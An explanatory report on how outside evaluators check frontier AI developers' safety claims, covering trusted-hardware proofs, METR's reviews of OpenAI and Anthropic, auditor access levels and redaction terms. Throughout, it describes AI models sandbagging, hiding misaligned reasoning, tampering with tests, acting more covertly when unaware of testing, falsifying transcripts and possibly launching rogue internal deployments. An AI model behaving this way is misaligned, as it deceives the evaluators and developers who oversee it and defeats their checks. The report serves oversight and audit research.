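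Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's trusted hardware, which had no GPU. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens per second. At the prices they list, this costs about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU use. Running without a GPU accounts for a factor of 21.7, and the protection roughly doubles the cost. With suitable GPUs, they expect an overhead as low as five times.

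The prototype's compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The hardware can attest that the compressed model was made from the uncompressed one, but a test score for either model is only an estimate of the other's score.

A signed score applies only to the weights with the published hash. Comparing hashes could have shown whether the pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 that AISI tested was identical to the released model, but not how large any difference was. The developer's public service may also add instructions, filters or tools, which the hash covers only if the two sides include them.

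The evaluator can then spot-check the public service. The provider keeps the full text and seed of every output and publishes a hash of these records. Only afterwards does the evaluator choose 300 outputs at random. A trusted execution environment loads the weights with the agreed hash and recomputes the outputs using a method such as Token-DiFR. If another model produced 1% of all outputs, the probability that the sample contains at least one of them is

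1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

by the same arithmetic that applies to a clean run of tests. The total number of outputs hardly matters. If another model produced 20% of the outputs, the rate that defeated the test of text samples, 14 recomputed outputs would be enough for the same probability.

This assumes that recomputation detects every substituted output. If it missed half of them, the probability of catching the provider would fall to 78%. If recomputation wrongly rejected 1% of honest outputs, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of accusing a provider that had substituted nothing. The evaluator must therefore require strong evidence before rejecting an output, which makes small changes hard to detect in short replies.

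*IMMACULATE* uses the same idea with cryptographic proofs. It relies on the argument that a provider gains little from cheating unless it cheats on a substantial share of requests, so proving a small random sample is enough. This argument is good for billing but weaker for safety, because a developer that used a different model for one important customer might change very few outputs, and a sample of 300 would probably miss them.

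### A genuine self-report can still be false

Proving that a model produced an output does not show that the output is true. Suppose a model denies having noticed a test, and the developer proves that the committed weights produced the denial. The evaluator then knows which model wrote the denial and in response to what prompt, but the proof would be just as valid if training had taught the model to deny noticing tests in every case. Similarly, a chain of thought can be authentic without accurately reflecting the model's reasoning.

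Trusted hardware could in principle also provide evidence from inside the model. The attested program could run a probe on the activations and sign the probe's score without showing the evaluator the activations or the weights. The evaluator would know the score was genuine, but the probe could still be wrong.

A proof also does not show that the model's input was accurate. When agents falsified transcripts in July, proofs could have exposed commands that the model never wrote, because the committed weights would not have produced them. But if the agents' altered software had given the model a false command result, a proof of the model's next step would still have been valid.

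## Outside reviews of evidence held by developers

A proof can tie an output to a set of weights, but it can't show how the developer trained the model, which unreleased models the company has, or how much its staff rely on them. That evidence is in the developer's files, and METR has examined some of it in a series of reviews since August 2025. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

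### Questions that only the developer can answer

A test score can understate what a model can do if the developer has trained the model to hide an ability or has an internal tool that makes it perform much better. METR can't rule out either possibility by running the model, so when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave OpenAI an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions for OpenAI to confirm or correct. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's assurances made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

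A checklist doesn't verify anything by itself. It does commit the developer to specific statements, which an employee or a later investigation can contradict.

In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers with its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Each answer supports an assumption behind METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk. METR had "not independently verified" the answers and assumed they were true. The last column of this table gives METR's other evidence on each point.

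| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Reasoning text from 81 runs, with no sign of deliberate underperformance |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its capabilities fit the trend expected from the growth in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Results on software tasks in line with the trend |
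| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and has shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Trials of two other ways of running the model as an agent, which seemed to work less well than METR's |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | None reported |
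| The assumptions behind METR's forecast are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | None that readers can see |

Some of these assurances are narrow. "No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, for example from rewarding answers that come with innocent-looking reasoning. A statement that OpenAI knows of no contrary evidence carries little weight unless OpenAI searched for it thoroughly.

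The forecast in the last row shows how confidential information can support a published figure. METR estimated the model's *time horizon* at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR then projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months. It assumed that OpenAI could have had similar models internally 60 days before the release, and its pessimistic projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Its case for low risk used a looser limit of 20 hours, and confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident in that limit. Readers can question the 60-day assumption but can't see the confidential information.

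METR also depended on OpenAI to know whether the model it was testing worked properly. METR sent OpenAI the checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR had been testing, and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI had to approve the final text, and METR cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

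### An answer that changed

The next developer METR reviewed was Anthropic, which had written its own safety case. In this 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models or leaving hidden weaknesses in code. It also argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

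METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what the reviewers saw between 20 August and late October: the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 did not exceed one of the company's capability thresholds. METR had previously measured the time horizons of several Claude models, but not for this review.

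Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. Anthropic was asked to confirm that the model did not do enough computation between visible tokens to reason about complex matters such as recognising a test. It was also asked whether the chain of thought had been free of direct training pressure, and whether Anthropic had ever seen the model, at any stage of training, try to make a test result misleading. METR could check only one item for itself, which was that its API access included the raw reasoning. Checking most of the others required information about the model's training or about Anthropic's internal tools and observations.

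METR then looked for a second source by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system. METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the checklist. A single interview is weak evidence that the answers were complete, since one employee may know little about some of the topics. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which gives many more people the chance to notice a mistake.

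The most informative check was METR's request for details about how much pressure training had put on the chain of thought. Anthropic had first answered that the amount was negligible. After METR's request, it investigated further and found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published information in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 about how it had dealt with such pressure in three models.

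A developer can evidently give a wrong answer about its training without meaning to mislead. In this case, METR's request led Anthropic to examine its records more closely. METR does not describe a separate check of the corrected answer, so the correction also rests on Anthropic's word. A developer that wanted to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer.

The new information weakened part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR replied that hiding a misaligned goal might not be a complex task. Training could have made hiding such goals a habit, especially if reasoning that mentioned them was penalised. METR made the same point about hiding awareness of being evaluated, and so considered Opus 4's good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that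 the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

METR asked about four other matters. Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitors. METR considered testing them on its own collection of examples of misbehaviour, but decided not to because the examples did not match what Anthropic was monitoring for. Anthropic also supplied evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It explained how it had estimated the growth between models in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. Anthropic said it had received no whistleblower reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy.

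METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. It found that Anthropic had removed relatively little and had marked each removal. In METR's view, the only removals that mattered to its assessment were the estimates of effective compute and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differ. Readers therefore learned that no large part of the argument was missing, which they could not have learned from the public version alone.

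The review also changed what Anthropic published. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the original points, although METR had added some new ones.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic published another sabotage risk report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR reviewed the original 11 February version separately. METR again saw an unredacted report and other internal materials.

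In its review of the February version, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anyone can consider that evidence without access to Anthropic's files. But it is better evidence about misuse of the public service than about sabotage inside Anthropic, where outsiders would be less likely to notice an incident.

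METR was more critical of a different report from the same month, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from the reviewers.

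One source of evidence was an internal survey about the use of the model, in which METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. One miscounted response could matter in a small survey, and it is hard to find from a summary alone.

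METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said that without other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with it. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low because, since the release of Opus 4.6, its own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

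METR also criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation. AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced researchers, which could create some of the same danger. By November, that possibility was the subject of METR's largest review.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Reviews of single models can miss a more capable model that the developer may already be using internally. In late 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. It planned to draw on real-world effects, extrapolation, tests of the most advanced models and information requested from the companies.

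METR published the first result, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. Outsiders had no other way to test these systems.

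METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. It concluded that, during those weeks, the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. This conclusion does not imply that they did so. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

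In March 2026, METR (2026) described an adversarial test it had run from inside Anthropic on the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. This kind of work can find weaknesses that the developer hasn't noticed and so couldn't disclose on a checklist. The resulting 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only a subset of METR's staff saw even a redacted version. METR at first published little about the findings, then gave more detail in the Frontier Risk Report.

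### Private and public versions of the same report

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only a document can check whether its argument is coherent, but not whether its factual claims are true. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

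In the other review, which concerned automated research, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, so it could compare Anthropic's public claim with what the company had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, though it said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

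Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

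### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR published this review on 5 November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that study, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

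thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, reproduces METR's summary of the data. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, spending on AI agents over time, and counts of code changes. It also saw headcounts, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of agreed topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

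METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about how to measure this acceleration. Their help probably improved the study, but it meant METR relied on the company under review to select and prepare some of the evidence. Unlike with the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, there is no simple test of whether a company has handed over all its relevant research metrics.

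METR's main quantitative evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is a ratio of two growth rates:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then

A ratio of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress on the index as two years did before. METR's results depended on which models it included and how it analysed the scores:

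| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with data from newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times (possibly nearer 1.3 or 3) |

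The overall judgement concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear definition of success, and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It also draws on evidence other than the index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

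Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's reasons why the index could mislead in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio too high. But the figure could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up again.

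METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls that figure very uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them, and because someone who finishes one part of a project 12 times faster may still have to wait for the rest.

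METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the reviewers simply found what they were looking for, although it doesn't show that their estimate is right.

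### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included a detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

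Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so worsen the risks that worry METR. He added that the information is commercially sensitive.

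The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, since a list of the methods that save the most research time would be useful to any competitor. But commercial interest would justify nearly the same redactions, and readers can't tell which reason applied to a given passage. Anthropic also planned to sell shares to the public later that month, so its rate of progress mattered to investors as well as to safety researchers.

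The missing evidence might not settle the question. thezvi reads METR as implying that the redacted material supports a stronger case, but METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

This gives outsiders a much weaker basis for scrutiny than the 2025 sabotage review did, in which METR considered only a few small redactions important. The November study does include a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can use it to see which conclusions lack public support, but not to test those conclusions. For example, METR's claim about training compute depends on figures that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

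Readers can examine the benchmark argument more closely. They can compare the results under different analyses to judge whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better summary, and compare the scores of released models with other testers' results. thezvi thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The scores of unreleased models rule out that interpretation, but outsiders cannot measure them independently.

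Further checks may become possible. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, and six METR employees have had employee-level access to the company's systems since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If Anthropic releases the models behind the latest scores, other testers can run the same benchmarks on them. They would still need to know which release is "Model 2", "Model 3" or "Model 4", because Anthropic gave METR different codenames from the ones it uses internally.

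## Access, redaction and the right to publish

The six METR employees inside Anthropic can see far more than an evaluator with only API access. But Anthropic withholds some information from them and can have material removed from their reports. Other outside evaluators work under similar and often stricter terms. These terms limit what evaluators can find out and how much of their evidence readers can examine.

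### What an evaluator may need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. *Grey-box* access falls between the two and gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Black-box access also varies. An evaluator limited to the public service must work within its filters and usage limits, which may hide what the model can do. A developer can instead provide a *helpful-only* version, which doesn't refuse requests.

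Access to information includes the training data, the developer's own test results and the design of its safeguards. Evaluators can use this information to find gaps in the developer's tests. They often have little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest arrangements that Charnock and colleagues consider exceed 20 working days.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to the standards named in the Code:

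| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the Code | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "State of the art" | Models much more capable than earlier ones |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

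AL1 is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since one successful demonstration proves it. Failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose. AL2 gives better evidence that the ability is absent, since the evaluator can measure more precisely and compare results with the developer's. A claim that the model would behave just as well if it didn't recognise the tests needs something like AL3, which allows experiments that suppress that recognition.

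In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the industry's best practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. They can support a claim such as "this model did not sabotage our tests" if the company's information is correct.

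AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. It could support a claim about how well a developer monitors its internal agents. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's November study of Anthropic has some of these features, but METR still relied on Anthropic to select part of the evidence.

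Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, because a change to the model can make those conclusions out of date within days.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies are reluctant to give access, so it would help to know whether an auditor can make up for it with other resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each network could see (access), how many queries it could make (data) and how many parameters it had (compute). For each combination they recorded the best performance

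P(access, data, compute)

that any of their designs achieved. Two combinations with the same P are interchangeable for that task. For example, if an auditor that sees only outputs needs 1,000 queries to match one that sees activations and makes 100, the missing access costs 900 queries.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
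| Detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to early layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer, with modest help from data and compute |

For kinds of lies missing from the auditor's training, more compute helped, but more access did not always help. How well compute can substitute for access therefore depends on the task, and a developer's offer of extra queries in place of activations may be adequate for some audits but not others. Access was decisive in the task where the developer cheats, which is also where an auditor has the least reason to accept a substitute.

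METR can't use these results to decide how large a budget to ask for. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, and "compute" means the size of the auditing network. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, most of the computing cost came from having a model read transcripts.

### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The most pressing reason today is that models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume this recognition affects every black-box result.

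Apollo supports this with an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate at which it acted covertly against its instructions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the reasoning while the model was working from it, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. Apollo also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which readings of the model's activations indicated unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8%.

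Apollo Research asks for raw reasoning, activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses the model's recognition that it is being tested during its own safety tests, as Anthropic does, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get every kind of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

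This request for equal access is the most convincing part of the case, because an outsider can't check a result without the means to reproduce it. The claim that activations will reveal what a model hides has weaker support. White-box tools gave little help to the automated auditors in AuditBench, and activation decoders often produce made-up details. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from better access, but the o3 results don't depend on its motives.

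Even white-box access to a finished model comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A model that its developer uses internally can do harm long before release. The risk also depends on how the developer monitors the model and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn from the weights.

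### Leaks, secrets and safeguards

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see a model's word probabilities through an API may be able to work out details of its architecture. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters may learn how to defeat them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass on technical knowledge, and supervising them takes the developer's staff time.

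Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards from other industries can probably reduce the risk. A developer can let evaluators run white-box experiments through a special API without handing over the weights. The developer can also record what evaluators do, limit their accounts to the files they need, and keep sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly, though the auditors would then depend on the summary.

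Evaluators can also set their own confidentiality rules. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer lends it an unreleased model, only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's outputs. They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

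Sometimes each side needs information that the other wants to keep private, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls a mutual privacy problem. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can help, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

These safeguards mostly prevent leaks, but they don't determine what an evaluator may publish, because the information that best explains a risk may also be a trade secret.

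### Negotiations over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

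Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The reply is consistent with the sources' account, since a company can control much of a report's content without approving every sentence. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

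In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories had already asked for evaluators to have full editorial control and for transparency about the terms of each evaluation. They also said that AI companies should not own the organisations that evaluate them or tie any reward to the findings. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models.

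### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
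| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute publicly | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

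METR's six employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR may question the redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

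UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the redactions as requests, limited to categories such as the three that METR can't see. But METR's right to dispute redactions suggests that Anthropic has the final word, since METR could otherwise refuse them. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study seem to have gone beyond these categories, though that study began before Anthropic announced the new terms, so different rules may have applied.

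Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while banks can't choose their regulators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so, and that without agreed standards the companies have leverage over what evaluators report.

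### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

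METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey METR proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo's pilot is the most closely tied to specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will now examine four such claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind it.

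Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe terms that differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models with raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
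| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI knows | Pre-approved researchers |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Can dispute them publicly | Can explain how they affect the conclusions | Can say whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

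The restriction on internal-only models is serious because an unreleased model ran most of the agents in the July attack, and under these terms Transluce could not publish what it found in such a model.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes interviews less useful as an independent check on the company's statements, because a fact that OpenAI has to confirm before publication becomes another assurance from the developer.

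Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

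Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over the assessors' staff and interviews. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) thezvi considers the projects worthwhile but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the dispute is mostly about whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, and on the published terms it hasn't yet.

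### How a redaction statement works

An evaluator writes a report using all the evidence it has. The developer marks what it wants removed, and the evaluator compares the two versions and publishes a *redaction statement*, a note on whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. Suppose an evaluator concludes that an unreleased model often recognises tests, and the developer removes the exact rates. The evaluator can use the statement to tell readers that unpublished figures support this conclusion.

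Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of what matters. A redaction statement also doesn't cover evidence that the developer never intended to publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in February, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but much of the evidence was unpublished, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

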